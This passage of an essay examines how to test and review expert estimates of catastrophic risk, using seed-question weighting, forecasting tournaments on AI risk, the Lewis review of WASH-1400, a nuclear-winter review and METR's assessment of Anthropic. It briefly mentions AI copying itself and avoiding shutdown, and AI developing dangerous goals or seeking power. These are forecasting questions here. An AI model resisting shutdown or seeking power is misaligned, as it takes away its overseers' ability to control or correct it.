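B's ranges missed the truth six times out of ten, so they were far too narrow. C's missed only once, as expected of 90% ranges, but C's median was too high on all ten questions. An unbiased expert would err in the same direction on all ten only about once in 500 tests. Checking only how often the ranges contained the truth would not reveal this constant error, and Kallen and Cooke's correlations could miss it too. B and C have almost the same score, so the assessor has to look at the counts to tell overconfidence from bias.

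The information score is higher for narrower ranges. For each question it is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the whole plausible range that lies in interval i. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, scores 1.15.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Suppose A and C score 0.55 for information and B scores 1.15. Even without a cut-off, A would get 99% of the weight, because calibration scores differ by factors of hundreds and information scores by factors of two or three. The method then uses these weights to combine the experts' full probability distributions, so the panel's answer can be one person's opinion.

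### Whether the weights help

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. About three quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, but only about one in twenty well-calibrated experts would score that low.

To test whether these differences were luck, the team randomly shuffled the answers within each panel to create 1,000 scrambled panels. If no expert were better than another, shuffling should make no difference on average. But in 42 of the 49 studies, the real panel had a higher average calibration score than the typical scrambled one. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others, at least on questions of the same kind.

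The weights also helped on questions that had not been used to set them. The team calculated weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting had a higher combined score than equal weighting in 42 studies, but most of the gain came from narrower ranges. The average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, so an assessor who mainly wants a well-calibrated range has less reason to use performance weights.

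How the assessor combines the answers may matter more than the weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, and the true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across all the studies, combining distributions with equal weights divided the typical error by 1.46, compared with averaging the medians. Combining them with performance weights divided it by 1.65, which is a 39% reduction, not the 65% that Cooke and colleagues report. Switching from equal weights to performance weights therefore reduced the error by only about 12%.

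The weights for a particular panel can also be unstable. In a 2018 ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the team tried all 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one trial, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their tests support the method but not any specific set of weights.

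A bigger limitation for catastrophic risks is that weights, like plain averages, cannot remove an error that every member shares. An assessor looking for systematic bias can make better use of the seed questions by testing the panel as a whole. By chance alone, the panel's combined median would be too high on at least nine of ten unrelated questions, or too low on at least nine, only about 2% of the time.

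### Finding seed questions for a catastrophe

Experts who do well on seed questions may not do well on the question of interest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that researchers can rarely check the final answers, so most of the evidence for the method comes from testing some seed questions against others. The best seed questions therefore depend on the same step in the chain as the disputed estimate. Cooke and colleagues suggest describing an experiment that would settle the matter if it were feasible, then looking for similar measurements that have not yet been published.

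Before the next wildfire season, an assessor of nuclear winter risk could ask Toon's group, Los Alamos and Livermore how high smoke from fires of a given size will rise and what share of it will reach the stratosphere. The Australian fires of 2019–2020 would not work as seed questions because every specialist knows the results. For laboratory accidents, Fouchier, Lipsitch and Inglesby could each have forecast how many infections the authorities would record over the next few years in laboratories like the one in Rotterdam. The test is fair only if critics answer the same questions as the community.

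Some steps, such as how a modern city would burn, have no good seed questions, and skill at predicting forest smoke may not carry over to them. An expert can also do well on seed questions by knowing the literature, but that knowledge helps little when the literature is wrong.

### Physicists' error bars

Scientists outside small, uncertain fields also give ranges that are too narrow. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, a 2012 reprint of a 1986 paper, Henrion and Fischhoff compared historical measurements and recommended values of quantities such as the speed of light with later, much more precise values. They found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors.

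In 1941, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The correct value is about 299,792, so the error was four times the stated margin. Several measurements from the 1930s had been too low by similar amounts, and combining them narrowed the margin without removing their shared error.

Physicists can calculate the random error in a measurement from how much repeated readings vary, but they have to judge how large any undiscovered fault in the apparatus might be. They are also likely to keep looking for mistakes when a result disagrees with the accepted value, and may stop once it agrees. Better instruments eventually expose these errors. Experts on catastrophic risks make the same kind of judgement without that correction, so there is little reason to expect their uncertainty ranges to be too wide.

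In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to judging false statements to be true. If experts on catastrophic risks have the same tendencies when they judge whether a danger is real, their estimates will be too high as well as too certain.

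### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasting tournaments test people on events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so they can't look up the answers. But Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find short-term events that indicate long-term outcomes.

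That year the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research organisation that Karger and Tetlock help to lead, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Many of the experts came to the tournament through organisations that work on existential risk. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts over four months. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

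The two groups disagreed most about AI. According to the tournament's 2023 report, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% and 6%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and subject-matter experts were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Their errors on particular subjects were much larger.

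| Question | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| The same for MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| The same for QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
| Probability of AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
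| Average of the four AI questions | 9.7% | 24.6% | |
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air in 2024, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. On each of the four AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved. If they count as a single outcome, the evidence favours the experts by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would require the outcomes to be independent.

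On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. In both fields, the experts expected more from their technology than the superforecasters did, which a selection effect could explain. Their higher expectations made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate, so the group that is more accurate in one field may not be in another.

Similar overall scores can therefore hide opposite errors on different subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports the same pattern in about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but forecasters systematically overestimated or underestimated outcomes in some highly consequential areas, so an assessor needs their record on the specific subject being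 assessed.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. A simple rule is worth including in any comparison, because two groups can have similar scores without either doing much better than the rule.

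### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

FRI found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risks by 2100, and none was statistically significant. The tournament therefore gives little reason to favor the estimates of either the more worried or the less worried participants.

Short-term skill could still be relevant despite this result, because thirty-eight questions measure skill imperfectly, which makes any real correlation look weaker. Many of the questions also could not separate the groups. Suppose one group gives an unlikely event a 1% chance and another gives it 3%. Each such event that fails to happen is weak evidence, like a year without a disaster, and it would take about 147 of them to favour the first group by 20 to 1. But a single event that does happen favours the second group by 3 to 1.

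Short-term questions should therefore include some on which the two sides' probabilities differ widely and neither is close to 0% or 100%. The next group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030.

### Forecasts of AI in 2025 and 2026

FRI has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds, with 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. This time experts and superforecasters largely agreed about AI, although superforecasters expected slightly less progress. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists also gave similar forecasts on average, but individual experts still disagreed widely.

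Several of the panel's forecasts can already be compared with results.

| Question | Median expert forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, by the end of 2030 | 33% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% | AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |
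| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The programming forecast comes from FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. It is weaker evidence than it looks because the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. The last forecast comes from FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey in April and May.

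The third row shows how agreement can mislead. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar probabilities that AI would help to solve one of these seven famous mathematical problems. Many who gave low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. An assessor comparing the groups would have found no gap and might have concluded that none was biased. A single event with a 10% forecast is weak evidence. The other three rows point in the same direction, but all four may reflect the same burst of progress.

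Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. This conclusion fits Todd's 2025 argument that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to include. But he also reports that his own forecasts mostly underestimated progress, including a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

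Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* tested whether people who worry about AI overestimate its progress. Of its 421 forecasters, three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The group's median forecasts for five technical tests were close on most, too low on a cybersecurity test and somewhat too high on a programming test. They expected three AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Their clearest overestimate was of public concern, as they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem and about 0.6% did. Forecasters who expected machines able to do every job by 2030 were about as accurate as the rest, which fits the tournament's finding that short-run accuracy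 is a poor guide to long-run views.

Another useful sign of bias is which group changes its mind. A well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so repeated changes in one direction suggest the earlier forecasts were biased. On a ten-point scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap roughly halved as the superforecasters moved towards the experts. If human-level AI arrives this century, the median superforecaster now expects it in 2047, three years before the median expert.

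When nobody can measure an outcome objectively, FRI asks panellists in these surveys to predict what the panel itself will say later. The answers are easy to misread as probabilities of the outcome. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the best description of 2030, which FRI first reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. This was wrong because someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose a scenario is also certain that most of the panel will not. FRI corrected the description after critics, including titotal, objected, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records.

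### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Seed questions and short-term forecasts don't show why two groups disagree about a catastrophe. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree carry out a joint study to find out what would settle the matter. FRI ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023 with 22 people, who spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and discussing their reasons online and in video calls.

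The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had eleven experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. FRI chose both groups because they disagreed strongly, so their estimates do not represent superforecasters or AI experts in general. The concerned group's starting median was 25%, eight times the median among AI experts in the tournament.

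| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Median year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

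An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The medians changed only slightly, and the discussion was not the main cause. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups expected powerful AI this century, but they disagreed about how soon it would far exceed human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from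 the observation that many species had died out after humans arrived.

### How the study scored cruxes

The participants looked for cruxes, which in this study were events, mostly before 2030, that would change their estimates of the long-term risk. For each event, a participant gave its probability q, the risk if it happened (p₁) and the risk if it did not (p₀). A good crux is one whose answer would remove a lot of uncertainty. A standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability p is its entropy,

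H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

and the share of that uncertainty a crux is expected to remove is

1 − [q H(p₁) + (1 − q) H(p₀)] / H(p)

In one of FRI's examples, a participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. The participant would lower that estimate to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. The formula gives this question a score of 5%, so learning whether the event happens would be about one twentieth as informative as learning whether the catastrophe will happen. For at least half the participants in each group, at least one question scored at least 5% to 10%.

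A crux can be informative to both sides without bringing them closer on average. Suppose the concerned side puts the risk at 25%, the sceptical side puts it at 1%, and both give an event a 40% chance. If the event happens, their estimates move to 40% and 2.2%. If it doesn't, they move to 15% and 0.2%. The gap becomes either 37.8 or 14.8 percentage points, and its probability-weighted average is 24, the same as before.

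To narrow the gap on average, the two sides must disagree about how likely the event is (unless their positions might cross). By the sceptics' forecasts, the expected narrowing is

(q of the concerned side − q of the sceptics) × (p₁ − p₀ of the concerned side)

If the concerned side thinks the event 20 percentage points more likely than the sceptics do, and its risk estimate would be 6 points higher with the event than without it, the sceptics should expect the gap between the two sides' risk estimates to narrow by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points. The concerned side should expect the gap to narrow by 0.2 times the sceptics' p₁ − p₀.

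One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, FRI expected the answer to reduce the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5%. Most of the disagreement therefore did not come from different expectations about the events in the study. Better questions may exist, and several answers together could reduce the gap more than any one of them, but FRI did not ask how the cruxes were correlated.

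The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. For both groups, another informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following peers may be sensible if they have good evidence, but each group's members may then change their views together, so their later agreement should not count as many separate opinions.

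### What a gap between insiders and outsiders shows

Let b₁ be the insiders' shared bias and b₂ the outsiders', both on a logarithmic scale. If each group is large enough for random errors to cancel out, the gap between their averages is b₁ − b₂, whatever the true risk is. A large gap shows that at least one group is biased but not which one, and the true risk could be higher or lower than both estimates.

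The gap sets a minimum for the larger bias, because at least one group must be wrong by half the gap or more on a log scale. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, a factor of about 167 apart. If we ignore random error, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of about 13 or more. The tournament's medians of 3% and 0.38% differ by a factor of 8, so the minimum is about 2.8. If there is no gap, b₁ and b₂ are about equal, but both can still be large, as the Millennium problem forecasts suggest.

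Superforecasters have a record of accuracy and usually less at stake, but their forecasts of AI progress in the tournament were further from the outcomes than the experts' forecasts. The results since then suggest that both groups underestimated the pace of progress. An assessor should therefore not treat superforecasters' estimates as neutral by default, or dismiss experts' higher risk estimates merely because superforecasters give lower ones.

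However, the record on AI progress does not show that the experts are right about catastrophe. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups already expected powerful AI by 2100, so its arrival would not settle whether it will develop dangerous goals or whether society will control it. Fast progress does count against the sceptics' view that AI will take centuries to displace humans, and it leaves less time to prepare. But an estimate of catastrophe includes several other steps, and neither group has much of a record of predicting those.

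In other fields, insiders may be the ones who lean too far towards alarm. Bright Line Watch surveys political scientists about threats to American democracy, and its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives the experts' forecasts both uncorrected and corrected for pessimism. This is a reason to test each community on its own subject before deciding which way to adjust its forecasts.

### AI systems as outside forecasters

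AI systems have made outside forecasts much cheaper. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable. In a direct comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

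A team of all 274 AI systems did much worse, losing to the professionals by about 12 points per question. Its size did not make up for its weaker members. Selecting forecasters by their record helped, as it did in Cooke's studies.

AI systems that forecast ordinary events well may not forecast catastrophes well. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if some other event occurred, among the tasks AI systems have not yet been shown to do well. An estimate of how much soot would reach the stratosphere after a nuclear war is one such forecast. The 241 models' answers about extinction also suggested that AI systems are trained on the published estimates, so they are not fully independent of the expert community they are supposed to check. An assessor can give the AI systems the same unpublished seed questions as the human experts,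 and ask about the catastrophe only after scoring the answers.

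## Setting up an independent review

Seed questions test the experts but not the assessment itself. An independent review is an examination of the assessment by people who neither produced it nor depend on those who did. Most published estimates have already passed a weaker check by journal referees.

### Why journal referees miss shared errors

A journal editor usually sends a paper to two or three specialists, who read it unpaid in a few hours and seldom rerun the code. They miss many weaknesses, even in their own subject. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* put eight deliberate weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who reviewed it found an average of two of the eight.

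At that rate, each referee has about a 25% chance of noticing a flaw, and three independent referees will all miss it 42% of the time (0.75³). Suppose the flaw is in an input from another discipline, such as the number of warheads in a paper on atmospheric physics, and a referee from the field has only a 5% chance of noticing it. All three will then miss it 86% of the time. Replacing one of them with a specialist in that discipline who has a 50% chance of noticing it lowers that to 45%. It would take sixteen referees from the field to do as well, even if their judgements were independent, which is unlikely in a small community.

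Referees also judge one paper at a time. If five papers use the same figure for the area burned at Hiroshima, each cites a published source, and no referee has an obvious reason to object. The problem becomes visible only when someone compares the five papers, which editors don't ask referees to do.

An independent review can cover the whole literature and include people from every discipline that supplies an input, but whether it does depends on choices made before it starts.

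### Six choices

An organisation that commissions a review of its own work can give reviewers its files immediately, and may be more willing to act on the result. But it also sets the question, and reviewers who are only allowed to check the arithmetic will not report that the scenario is unrealistic. A legislature has less to protect and can compel people to hand over records, though it may want an answer in time for a vote. Critics have the strongest motive to pay for a thorough review, but few people will trust the result. Who controls the review matters more than who funds it. A funder with an interest in the result does limited harm if it pays in advance and has no say over the question or the text, while a neutral funder that can stop publication is more dangerous.

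If the commissioner picks the members, the panel can start quickly and include people with security clearances, but the commissioner will probably choose people they already trust. A scientific academy is slower, but it has a reputation to lose if it appoints obvious partisans. In a bitter dispute, each side could name a third of the panel and those members could agree on the rest, so that somebody looks for errors in each direction. Whoever picks the members should publish the members' past statements on the subject as well as their financial interests, because a panel with no financial conflicts may still contain nobody who ever doubted the estimate.

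The third choice is how much expertise from the field to include. A panel with none can spend months on objections that specialists answered long ago, but one with too much will share the field's assumptions. The same concern applies to safety reports on particle colliders written by physicists at the laboratories that run them. A reasonable compromise is to hear specialists from every camp as witnesses, give them a minority of the seats, and fill the rest from the disciplines that supply the assessment's inputs. For nuclear winter, the remaining seats would go to a war planner, a fire engineer, a cloud physicist, a statistician and someone who knows what buildings are made of.

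Any reader can repeat a review based on published papers, but its reviewers miss unpublished runs and settings that exist only in the code. Confidential access lets reviewers see both, but readers then have to trust them. Reviewers can reduce the need for that trust by listing what they had to withhold and stating which conclusions depend on it.

Reviewers can spot an unreasonable assumption by reading the assessment, but they need a calculation to see how much it affects the result. A full rerun takes a lot of work, and a panel that builds its own model becomes another party to the dispute. It is usually enough for the reviewers to choose the two or three most influential inputs, write down their own values for them, and run the original model with those values.

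The last choice is whether to publish dissenting views and a reply from the assessment's authors. Officials find a unanimous report harder to ignore, and the effort to agree can clear up misunderstandings, but it can also weaken the wording until everyone can accept it. If three members put a probability at 1%, 5% and 30%, those numbers are more useful than a joint statement that the risk is uncertain, so members should record their estimates before drafting begins. The authors need a published reply because reviewers also make mistakes. If they negotiate changes to the draft review in private instead, outsiders cannot tell whether a change corrected an error or suppressed a finding.

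### WASH-1400 and the Lewis review

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a large study of the risk of reactor accidents, led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT. Its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published the final version, the Reactor Safety Study, in October 1975. The study is usually known by its report number, WASH-1400.

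Commercial reactors had not operated long enough for anyone to estimate the risk of a meltdown by counting past ones. Rasmussen's team drew event trees, which start with a failure such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. It used fault trees to trace the failure of a safety system back to the valves, pumps and human mistakes that could cause it. The team multiplied the probabilities along each branch for two reactors and applied the results to a hundred. Its central estimate for a core meltdown was 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300. The executive summary compared the danger to the public from a hundred reactors with the danger from meteorites.

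After pressure from Congress, especially Representative Morris Udall, the regulator appointed seven reviewers in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. It had published the study under review, but it chose people who disagreed with one another. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, was a critic of the study. Herbert Kouts had run the regulator's own safety research, and Walter Loewenstein worked for the electricity industry's research institute.

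The group reported in September 1978. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that their margins of error were "greatly understated". It blamed a lack of data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty from one step to the next.

Failures with a common cause, such as a fire that disables two pumps, show the difficulty. Suppose each pump fails one time in 1,000. Both fail one time in a million if the failures are independent, and one time in 1,000 if the pumps always fail together. When Rasmussen's team did not know how dependent two failures were, it often used the geometric mean of these two extremes, here about 1 in 32,000. Lewis's group criticised this method because nothing about the pumps supports that figure over one ten times higher or lower.

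The reviewers found errors in both directions. The study overstated the risk because it could not allow for operators who improvise during an accident, and because regulators' habitual caution had influenced some uncertain inputs. It also understated the risk, because its list of possible accidents had gaps and it treated common causes poorly. The reviewers found it very difficult to weigh these errors against each other. They also thought that the executive summary described the study poorly and that outside comments on the draft had been handled inadequately. But they considered the event and fault trees a real advance and wanted the regulator to use them more.

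In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It did not withdraw the rest of the study or reject the method.

About ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. Operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

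American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. At the study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per year, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 2%, and at its upper bound it was about 11%. The accident therefore suggests that the central estimate was too low for American reactors as a whole, but a single event cannot show by how much. One accident in 400 reactor-years is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 7,800 to 1 in 84 per year (a 90% interval), which includes the study's upper bound. The study had also not analysed this reactor or any other of its design. The study's prediction that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant held up well at Three Mile Island, where the containment building kept the release of radiation small.

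The accident more clearly supports a less famous part of the Lewis review. The study's event trees had shown that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors contributed heavily to the risk, but regulators concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Lewis's group complained that regulators' priorities did not reflect the study's results. All three of those contributors were present at Three Mile Island. A reviewer who checks only the headline figure can miss an assessment's most useful findings, such as the major sources of risk.

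### The National Academies on nuclear war

Congress ordered the 2025 review of nuclear war through a defence law for fiscal year 2021, and the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons paid for it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, convened a committee that Ross describes as having expertise in a wide variety of disciplines. That breadth helped with inputs that climate scientists seldom check, such as how much of its arsenal a country would fire.

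The task excluded radioactive fallout, so the committee's conclusions cover only part of the environmental damage. Whatever the reason for the exclusion, a reader who takes the report as a full account will underestimate the harm, even if the committee assessed everything else carefully.

According to the National Academies, the committee worked in two phases. It first used classified information to evaluate computer models of the particles that nuclear explosions and fires would release. It then reviewed the unclassified science on the whole sequence, from the choice of targets to the effects on society. The classified phase gave the committee evidence that university researchers cannot normally see about the release of particles, the step where the rival estimates differ most. But outsiders cannot check how the committee used that evidence.

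The National Academies committee did no quantitative modelling. It set out four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but did not connect any of them to an outcome, such as how much a war with 150 warheads would cool the planet. It concluded that the accumulated uncertainties, missing data and untested models "fundamentally constrain" any precise estimate of the consequences. Its many recommendations included a coordinated comparison of models, but it did not rank them by importance.

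The committee's verdict is correct but modest. A government deciding whether to store food needs only a rough probability that the cooling would be severe, not a precise forecast. The committee could have asked each member for that probability, or rerun an existing model with the committee's own values for the disputed inputs. It did neither, which avoided adding its own estimate to a field with too many shared ones, but readers cannot tell how much its criticisms would change the existing estimates.

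Ross calls the report comprehensive but circumspect, and notes that it mostly avoided judging which of the rival studies were more credible. He is more critical of the weapons laboratories and their interest in the answer. He also recalls that in the 1980s Edward Teller argued that there were too many uncertainties for anyone to know whether a nuclear war could cool the climate, though he did not directly deny that it could. A finding of uncertainty can therefore suit one side of a dispute. That is a reason to ask for probabilities, though it doesn't show that the committee was biased.

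The committee wants the National Nuclear Security Administration, which funded the review, to convene experts on war scenarios and coordinate better maps of urban fuel. The agency has access to military experts that few others have. But if researchers adopt its scenarios and maps as standard, one interested party will have shaped two of the most important inputs. A joint group with university researchers would be safer.

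The United Nations panel due to report in 2027 has a different sponsor, the General Assembly, which commissioned it in December 2024. Ross describes it as the first UN study of the subject since 1988. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour, and the United States abstained. Many states without nuclear weapons support a treaty that bans them, and the prospect of a global climate disaster is part of their case, so the panel's sponsors also have interests, mostly opposed to those of the American agency. If the panel and the American committee agree on a disputed input, their agreement will be better evidence than either report alone, provided they did not both take it from the same papers.

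### METR inside Anthropic

The third review concerned a private company, Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR to examine its data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI itself, and this estimate led several forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

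Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's review took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. The reviewers held around fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

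Access changed the evidence in two ways. First, METR could include models that Anthropic had never released. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then resumed its old rate. The internal models made that explanation much harder to defend.

The second was that METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. As Brinsa recounts, Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up work greatly, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, though it was plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and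 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording understated the acceleration by leaving out how close the estimate was to 2.

Such a small difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met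 the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

The published data are not enough to tell whether the company was above or below 2. METR's main estimate from test scores was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Most of the team, but not all, settled on about 2, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

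METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. A table in the assessment lists the kinds of evidence that METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version, notes that the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are among the redactions. An outsider can therefore examine the 1.9 figure but has to take the attribution to AI largely on trust.

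There are reasons to give METR some of that trust. It reached a conclusion that its own staff had not expected, according to Mowshowitz, and it criticised the company that had given it access, as it had done before. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. METR also disclosed that one member of the November team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

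There are other reasons not to rely on METR alone. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. METR itself acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, so an evaluator can depend on the companies it reviews even if it takes no fee from them.

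A review without redactions can be less open than a redacted one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. But the three reviewers had seen only the company's internal version of the report, so Anthropic had much less to redact, and the public learned less from their review than from the heavily redacted November assessment.

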